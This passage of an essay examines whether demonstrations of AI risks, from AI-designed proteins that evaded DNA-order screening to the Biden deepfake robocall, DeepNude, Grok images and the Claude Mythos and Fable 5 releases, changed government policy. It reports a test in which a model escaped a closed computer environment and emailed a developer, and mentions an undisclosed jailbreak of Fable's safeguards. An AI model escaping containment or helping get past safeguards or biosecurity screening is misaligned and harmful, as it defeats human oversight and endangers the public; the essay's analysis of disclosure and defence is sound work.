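Someone who designs a protein on a computer usually has to buy the DNA that encodes it. Many suppliers check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Defenders therefore have a chance to stop an attack when the DNA is ordered, and researchers who find a weakness in the screening have someone to report it to.

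A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found such a weakness in late 2023. To test whether AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous proteins, they generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. The programs were good at recognising the natural proteins but much worse with the altered ones, and one missed about three quarters of them. The variants were different enough from known threats to evade the suppliers' software, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

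Before publishing, the researchers told government officials, DNA suppliers and the developers of the screening software what they had found, then spent about ten months working with them on updates. When they repeated the test, the updated programs caught an average of 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still work. The paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the discovery.

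The team borrowed this practice, coordinated disclosure, from software security, but its embargo was about eight times as long as the usual 90 days. The long embargo was workable because few organisations needed to know. The main suppliers already belonged to an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and several used the same screening programs. CERT/CC had no comparable list of contacts when it warned about image classifiers.

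The 97% figure leaves out altered proteins that the team's models predicted were unlikely to work, and those predictions can be wrong. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that researchers have tested only some AI-designed proteins of this kind for function in the laboratory. The true share of working toxins that would get past the updated programs could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

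Even so, a 3% miss rate is less worrying here than for a chatbot. An attacker can send a chatbot hundreds of messages at almost no cost, but someone who placed 100 orders for disguised toxins could expect about 97 to be flagged, each with a customer's name and delivery address attached. This protection depends on suppliers running the software and following up the flags, and in 2025 no general US law required them to do either.

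The team also had to let other scientists check the work. They gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Applicants explain who they are and what they want to do, and experts review each request, with stricter conditions for more dangerous material. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full public data. It partly answers the complaint that nobody can check withheld results, though someone still has to decide whom to admit, as with Project Glasswing. Microsoft provided money to keep the system running because the data may stay dangerous for many years.

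The repair may not last as long as the access system. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss proteins that do the same harm with an unfamiliar sequence. It proposes predicting what a protein does instead, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues returned to the problem in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. The 13 authors include staff of two large DNA suppliers and several developers of screening software. The collaboration has therefore continued after the first repair, and it may prove more useful than that repair.

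### Test tubes at the White House

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube onto the White House grounds in 2023. It held a dozen test tubes with ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly. An AI chatbot had given him the recipe. He was there to brief officials on how such systems could teach people to make dangerous viruses. His company, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing Anthropic's models for this danger.

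Casagrande's box of ingredients gave officials something they could see without giving the public a recipe, but it proved less than it seemed to. He was an expert who could tell good instructions from bad ones, and a novice might have followed the chatbot's bad instructions and failed. He also hadn't assembled the ingredients. The briefing couldn't show how much of the recipe he could have found in a library, so it didn't measure how much the chatbot added. It was better evidence that someone could obtain the ingredients, which is a direct argument for checking who buys them.

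On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included rules for that kind of check. It required the White House science office to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and required agencies that fund life science to make their grant recipients buy from suppliers that followed it. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* suggested that readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an order about AI.

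Casagrande may have influenced the order, since the timing and the subject both fit, but the government had wanted screening for much longer. It first issued guidance to suppliers in 2010, proposed a revision in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and published the final version in October 2023, a few weeks before Biden signed the order. Others were also making the same argument. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI could soon help many more people carry out biological attacks.

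No published draft or official's account shows that the briefing changed the text of the executive order on AI. The briefing is very unlikely to have given officials the idea of screening DNA orders, but it may have helped persuade them to include screening in the executive order, which set a deadline for it and tied it to federal funding.

### US rules on DNA screening since 2023

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) and took 182. Suppliers declared their own compliance with the framework, which also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A change of president then disrupted it.

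| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's order requires a screening framework |
| 29 April 2024 | The science office publishes it |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| 26 April 2025 | Recipients of federal money are due to start buying only from compliant suppliers |
| 5 May 2025 | A new order from Trump tells agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days |
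| August 2025 | The deadline passes without a replacement |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues a new national policy |
| October 2027 | The new policy is due to take full effect |

Revoking the order didn't automatically cancel the framework, so the May 2025 order still had to deal with it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gave laboratories a start date for the buying rule, and the May 2025 order came only nine days after that date. Laboratories had hardly begun to comply when they learned that the rule would change.

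The replacement was 15 months late, likely in part because few people were left to write it. The Jerusalem Post, relaying the Washington Post, reports that about 30 people worked on biological security at the White House by the end of Biden's term. Trump's administration cut the team, and at times nobody there worked solely on the subject.

The eventual policy is stricter than the one it replaced. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified program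 hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-checked conditions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

NIST will also attack the screening programs to test them, much as Wittmann and Horvitz's team did. Under the old framework, a supplier with outdated software could declare itself compliant in good faith. A verified program should have to keep up with new ways of disguising a sequence, if NIST keeps its tests current.

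The policy still leaves large gaps. It applies only to people and organisations that take federal money for life science, so a private company or an individual can buy from a supplier that checks nothing. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes several American experts who welcome the policy but doubt its reach. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about people who split an order between suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that, for benchtop machines already in laboratories, the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

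Splitting orders is an old problem. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* had already criticised the 2024 framework for not fully dealing with it and proposed that suppliers share data.

A later president could also withdraw the new policy, as Trump withdrew Biden's order. Only Congress can apply screening to every buyer and make it hard to reverse. Bills in both chambers would do this. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter (reported in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026), but neither bill had become law by mid-November.

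Demonstrations explain only part of this pressure. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, support from industry, and biosecurity incidents. The industry has a commercial reason to want a law, since suppliers that pay for screening compete with others that don't. But the Microsoft-led study has at least given campaigners a recent example, which AEI uses to argue for universal screening.

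### Why the results differed

| | Urbina and Ekins, 2022 | Casagrande, 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz's team, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audience | Weapons experts, then the public | White House officials | Officials, DNA suppliers and software developers |
| What the public got | The general idea and the number of molecules | A description of the box, a year later | The weakness, the test results and the repair |
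| Who got the details | Reviewers | Officials, in part | The people making the repair, then approved applicants |
| Was there a fix? | No single one | Partly: checks on buyers | Yes, updated software |
| What remained in late 2026 | Talks and recommendations | Possibly a share in the DNA rules, which a new policy had replaced | The updates, the access system and continuing joint research |

Wittmann and Horvitz's team had the easiest task politically, because the people they told could repair the weakness themselves without waiting for a law, and a change of president didn't undo their work. Casagrande's audience could also act quickly, but a later president can revoke an earlier one's orders. Urbina and Ekins reached far more people than either, but those people had no obvious next step.

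Publishing the dangerous details would probably not have improved any of these results. The software developers already had what they needed. Officials contacted Ekins within weeks, so they evidently took him seriously without the recipe. The DNA rules stalled because a new administration cut staff and missed its own deadline, and publishing a recipe for a virus would not have prevented that.

The details might have mattered more to people who doubt that AI designs work. The Congressional Research Service still told Congress in November 2026 that such designs "may not be viable". But publishing a list of molecules or sequences can't settle that doubt unless somebody makes them. Researchers can reduce the doubt more safely by having AI redesign harmless proteins and testing in the laboratory how many still work.

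## What governments did after demonstrations

A law that follows a demonstration may have been on its way already. For example, the US rules on DNA screening came soon after Casagrande's White House briefing, but officials had been working on them for years. Four tests help to judge whether a demonstration changed policy:

1. The official text, or the people who wrote it, cite the demonstration.
2. The process was not already under way.
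3. No larger event explains the timing.
4. The measure lasted.

A citation alone is weak evidence that a demonstration led to a measure, because officials like to attach vivid examples to decisions they have already made. Laws also seldom name the events behind them, so the lack of a citation doesn't prove much either. A demonstration may have sped up a measure that fails the second test, so its effects on content and timing should be judged separately. The fourth test is about whether policy really changed, since a court or a new administration can undo a measure regardless of its cause.

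### The fake Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election.

The political consultant Steve Kramer had written the script. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, he paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording with commercial software from ElevenLabs, and a calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. All evening, confused voters called the number shown on the caller ID, which belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

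Kramer said he had meant to warn people. *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (Ramer, 2024) reports that Kramer was frustrated with the slow pace of AI regulation and had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. He estimated that he spent $500 and generated $5 million in media coverage.

There are reasons to doubt this account. Kramer had recently worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, though Kramer and the Phillips campaign both say the campaign knew nothing about the calls. Kramer came forward only after Paul Carpenter, the street magician who made the recording, had told reporters about him. Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails. In NBC News' *Democratic operative admits to commissioning fake Biden robocall that used AI* (2024), Kramer says he was waiting for the South Carolina primary to finish, and that confessing at once would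 have defeated the purpose. That could be true, but someone who planned to confess within weeks would have had little reason to want the emails deleted.

The FCC announced on 8 February that the country's 1991 robocall law covers AI-generated voices, so callers need the recipient's consent to use them. Kramer gave his explanation more than two weeks later, which means the FCC was responding to what looked like an attack on an election. The ruling is therefore not evidence that officials listen to warnings, whatever Kramer intended.

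### What the robocall changed

Kramer claimed the rules would never have changed without him, and compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws. The speed of the ruling seems to support him, since the commissioners adopted it on 2 February, 12 days after the calls.

But the FCC had reached the same view months earlier. In October 2023 it published a draft inquiry, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, which said that the law's restriction on artificial voices "encompasses current AI technologies that generate human voices". The FCC opened the inquiry in November and asked for comments. On 16 January, five days before the robocall, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this reading.

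The FCC's final ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), mentions the robocall only in a footnote, alongside a news report about scammers who imitate people's relatives. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks gave the robocall more prominence in his statement, but he also wrote that the FCC was responding to the attorneys general. Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel listed deceptive election calls alongside a fake Tom Hanks advertising dental plans.

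The ruling therefore only partly passes the first test. Its content fails the second, because the FCC had written down the same conclusion three months before the calls. The robocall does seem to have affected the timing. NBC News reports that the FCC sped up its plans because of it, and a call imitating the president two days before a primary explains a decision in early February better than any other fake on Rosenworcel's list. But the comments were already in and nobody opposed the conclusion, so the FCC could have decided soon anyway. The robocall probably brought the ruling forward by some weeks or months.

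The FCC's AI ruling has also become less secure. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the robocall law. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026) describes how an appeals court then rejected the FCC's requirement that people consent in writing to prerecorded sales calls. Troutman, another law firm, expects challenges to the AI ruling too, because a court might decide that a copy of a real person's voice isn't "artificial". But courts could still choose to agree with the FCC. In 2023, before the ruling, another appeals court had described artificial voices as including human-sounding voices produced by AI.

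The FCC proposed further rules for AI-generated calls in August 2024, in a notice published in the Federal Register (FCC, 2024). Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the agency was still developing AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency and has since shown signs of loosening regulation.

### The fine and the acquittal

In September 2024, eight months after the calls, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

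The fine didn't depend on the February ruling. The FCC imposed it under a 2009 law against falsifying caller ID to defraud or harm people. Inside Global Tech (2024) points out that the agency didn't accuse Kramer, or Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried many of the calls, of breaking the robocall law. A human impressionist who used the same false number could have received the same fine. The FCC had already fined the people behind a 2020 voter-suppression robocall more than $5 million, and that case involved no cloned voice.

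Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. These checks may protect people better than Kramer's fine, because Lingo can stop other callers who fake their numbers.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all charges on 13 June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer testified that the calls were a warning about AI, but his lawyers also argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. The jurors may have accepted those arguments without believing that the calls were a warning, so the acquittal doesn't mean that someone can lawfully deceive voters to prove a point.

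Kramer also lost a civil case because he never responded to it. A judge in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire approved a default judgment against him on 21 November 2025 (*League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer, LLC*, 2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay either the $22,500 he owes to three voters or the FCC's fine. An unpaid fine is a poor deterrent, but most people would want to avoid a trial that could end in decades in prison.

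Kramer could have made his point without the Biden call. He had already sent 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina a poll in a clone of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice, and he told NBC News that the response rate was four times higher than for an ordinary automated call. If he had run that test on volunteers and published the result, regulators would have learned how persuasive a familiar voice is, and nobody would have received false advice about voting.

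### DeepNude and Virginia's law

DeepNude was a ready-to-run program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude image of her. Its anonymous creator released it for profit in June 2019, charging $50 for a paid version, and didn't present it as a warning. The news site Motherboard reported on it on 26 June, and the creator withdrew it the next day, saying people were too likely to misuse it.

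By then, people had copies, so the creator's change of mind came too late to stop the program, as with ARTEX. GitHub removed several copies in July, but others kept circulating. In *Automating Image Abuse* (2020), the security company Sensity described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that apparently used a version of DeepNude's code. People had used the bot to make fake nude images of more than 100,000 women.

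Articles often mention DeepNude alongside a Virginia law on fake nude images, but the law was passed before the app's release. Virginia already punished people who shared real nude images of somebody to harass or intimidate them, and the new law extended this to fake ones. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2019 and the governor signed it in March, about three months before anyone could download DeepNude. The law took effect on 1 July, as most new Virginia laws do, four days after DeepNude was withdrawn.

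The law therefore fails the second test, and DeepNude can't have affected even its timing. Congress was also already discussing deepfakes. Representative Yvette Clarke had introduced a bill on them on 12 June, but it never became law.

### Laws that followed victims

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the first federal law to deal with sexual deepfakes, on 19 May 2025, almost six years after DeepNude. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

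Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the bill in June 2024. Cruz repeatedly cited Elliston Berry, from Texas. In 2023, when she was 14, a classmate used AI to make nude images of her and her friends and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get the images removed. Berry and other victims then campaigned for the law.

DeepNude plausibly contributed to the law by popularising tools of this kind, whose victims then persuaded Congress to act, though the classmate could have used a tool with no connection to DeepNude. Even if it did contribute, this history counts against publishing as a way to get legislation. DeepNude and its copies had already shown what such software could do, but Congress passed a law only after years of abuse, when victims who could describe what had happened to them asked for one.

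The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish nonconsensual intimate images but doesn't ban the tools used to make them. Governments gave these tools more attention in 2026, after people began using the social network X's chatbot, Grok, in late December 2025 to produce sexualised images of women and children on a large scale. Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. In January the British government said it would use a bill already before Parliament to ban tools designed to make nude images of people. European lawmakers proposed adding a similar ban to the EU's AI Act.

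The two blocks pass the first three tests, since officials named Grok as the reason and acted while the abuse was happening. They fail the fourth because they were temporary. The British ban is a weaker case, because the government had already promised it in mid-December, before the worst of the abuse. The US Senate also passed a bill in January to let victims sue people who make such images, but it had passed an earlier version in 2024.

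Nobody released Grok to prove a danger. Like the Take It Down Act, these measures responded to widespread harm to recognisable victims.

### Claude Mythos Preview before the public release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months before it released any model of that family to the public, so what officials did about the announcement can be separated from what they did about the release.

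| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Selected organisations |
| By 13 April | Reports appear of a US warning to bank chiefs | Selected organisations |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on reviewing powerful models | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and gives Mythos 5 to partners | The public, for Fable 5 |
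| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues a directive, and Anthropic shuts off both models | No customers |
| August | Programmers are using Fable again | The public, for Fable |

Within a week of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest US banks about the model's risks. Mosk also quotes the governor of the Bank of England as saying the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

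There is strong evidence that this model prompted the warning. Bessent and Powell referred to it specifically, they acted almost immediately, and there is no sign that they had already planned a warning. Outsiders did not need a published tool to persuade them. But the warning didn't require the banks to do anything, so there is little to apply the fourth test to.

The announcement included specific results. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026), the lawyer Katherine Forrest recounts Anthropic's report that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. In one test, Anthropic asked it to try to escape from a closed computer environment, and it did, then emailed one of the developers to say so. Officials also had ways to check such claims. One of the banks, JPMorganChase, was a Glasswing partner and could try the model itself. The US government's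 own testing centre, CAISI, gave the model a score of 57.2 on a test of building exploits, compared with 40.7 for the best model from another American company. Restricted access thus gave officials much of the confirmation that advocates of publishing expect from public code, though a hobbyist making the same announcement would have had no bank to confirm it.

The order of 2 June is the most important candidate for a policy change, since it came after what Forrest calls a completely hands-off approach lasting more than a year. It set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. The government would decide which models qualify, using benchmarks it may keep secret. The developer would then work with the government and "select trusted partners" to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A presidential memorandum on AI and national security followed three days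 later, but it aimed mainly to speed up the government's own use of AI.

The order came before Fable 5 was available, so it can't have been a reaction to that release. Forrest treats Mythos Preview as the public part of the order's background. The timing supports her, and so does the order's subject, giving trusted partners a model first, which Anthropic had just done with Glasswing. But her argument relies on these two points, and she quotes no passage of the order that names Mythos Preview.

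The other tests give mixed results. The order extended existing voluntary government testing, such as CAISI's 2025 test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Forrest mentions the growing military use of AI as a second influence. Other companies' models were also improving and might have led to a similar order by the autumn. Mythos Preview probably explains why the order came in June. Six months is too short to judge whether the review will last, and developers can decline to take part.

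### The directive that shut off Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Three days later the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to cut off foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't easily tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

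Anthropic and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave different accounts of the reason for the order. According to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, the letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused.

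Anthropic replied that it had watched a demonstration of the technique, and that the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore thought the jailbreak didn't help attackers do anything they couldn't already do. Sacks answered that neither the partner nor the government considered it minor.

Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute because nobody had published the jailbreak and no independent panel had tested it. CAISI might have been able to test it, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive.

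If the jailbreak was the cause, a private demonstration led to a binding order within days. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the government that his researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Someone in his position can easily reach the White House. An independent researcher with the same jailbreak might have waited months for a response, and would have had more reason to publish it.

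The jailbreak may have only triggered a directive that officials had prepared before Fable 5 came out, according to another report, from The Washington Post and also relayed by Gizmodo. Officials were reportedly angry that, before telling them, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic later withdrew that company's access.

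Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, and the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. But the form of the directive fits the second account better. Banning foreigners is an odd response to a jailbreak, which works just as well for American criminals, but it makes sense for an administration worried about China. However, the administration may have used export controls only because they were the quickest legal power available.

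The directive therefore does poorly on the second and third tests, and it didn't last. Forrest wrote on 30 June that the models were still unavailable, so the shutdown went on for at least 18 days. The public could use Fable again by August, since Madhavapeddy tried it then on the flaw in his OCaml library. In November, Anthropic announced the successors to both models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

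The shutdown also took a tool away from defenders. American Banker quotes the AI consultant Brian Roemmele complaining that security teams using the models to look for flaws suddenly had nothing. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers.

The directive could take effect only because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls. It would not have affected the thousands of copies of ARTEX.

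### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main backer | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
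| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties |

No sponsor is known to have credited a published proof-of-concept for any of the three bills. That alone is weak evidence, but the bills' main provisions are more informative. If tools such as ARTEX had been the main inspiration, the bills would probably include rules about publishing attack software. They instead deal with companies that develop the most advanced models, and ARTEX contains no model. The bills would give the government more say over a release like Fable 5's, but little over an engineer who posts an attack framework on GitHub.

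The dispute over Fable 5 may have made such bills more attractive, because it left the government using export controls for a job that Congress had never clearly assigned to anyone. This is a guess based on the bills' subject and timing, and several other events of 2026 could explain their appeal equally well. The break-ins with ARTEX, for example, could have made legislators more worried about AI in general.

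A more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also has no known connection to a published attack. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). A working attack on today's software would be only indirect evidence that such a ban is needed.

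### The cases compared

The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that the demonstration or release caused the official act, not how much the act achieved. For instance, the evidence for the FBI and CISA alerts is rated strong because the agencies named ARTEX, although the alerts only gave advice.

| Case | Form of demonstration | Official act | Delay | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
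| DeepNude, 2019 | Ready-to-run tool | Virginia's law on fake nude images | None: signed three months earlier | None |
| DeepNude, 2019 | Ready-to-run tool | Take It Down Act | Almost six years | Very weak, since victims' campaigns explain it better |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | Paper without the recipe | No known binding measure | Not applicable | None |
| Casagrande's test tubes, 2023 | Private briefing | DNA-screening rules in an executive order | Less than a year | Weak, since work was under way |
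| Biden robocall, 2024 | Live deception of voters | FCC ruling on AI voices | 12 days | Weak for the content, moderate for the timing |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Live deception of voters | $6 million fine | Eight months | Strong, but as punishment under an older law |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Mass misuse of a public product | Temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | Weeks | Strong, but a response to victims |
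| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Announcement with restricted access | Warning to bank chiefs | Within a week | Strong |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Announcement with restricted access | Executive order on voluntary review | Eight weeks | Moderate |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | Private demonstration | Directive cutting off foreign users | Within three days of Fable's release | Weak to moderate, since officials may have prepared it earlier |
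| ARTEX, July 2026 | Ready-to-run tool | FBI and CISA alerts | About four months to the first | Strong, but a response to break-ins |
| Frontier AI bills, 2026 | No particular demonstration | Three proposals, none yet law | Not applicable | None known |
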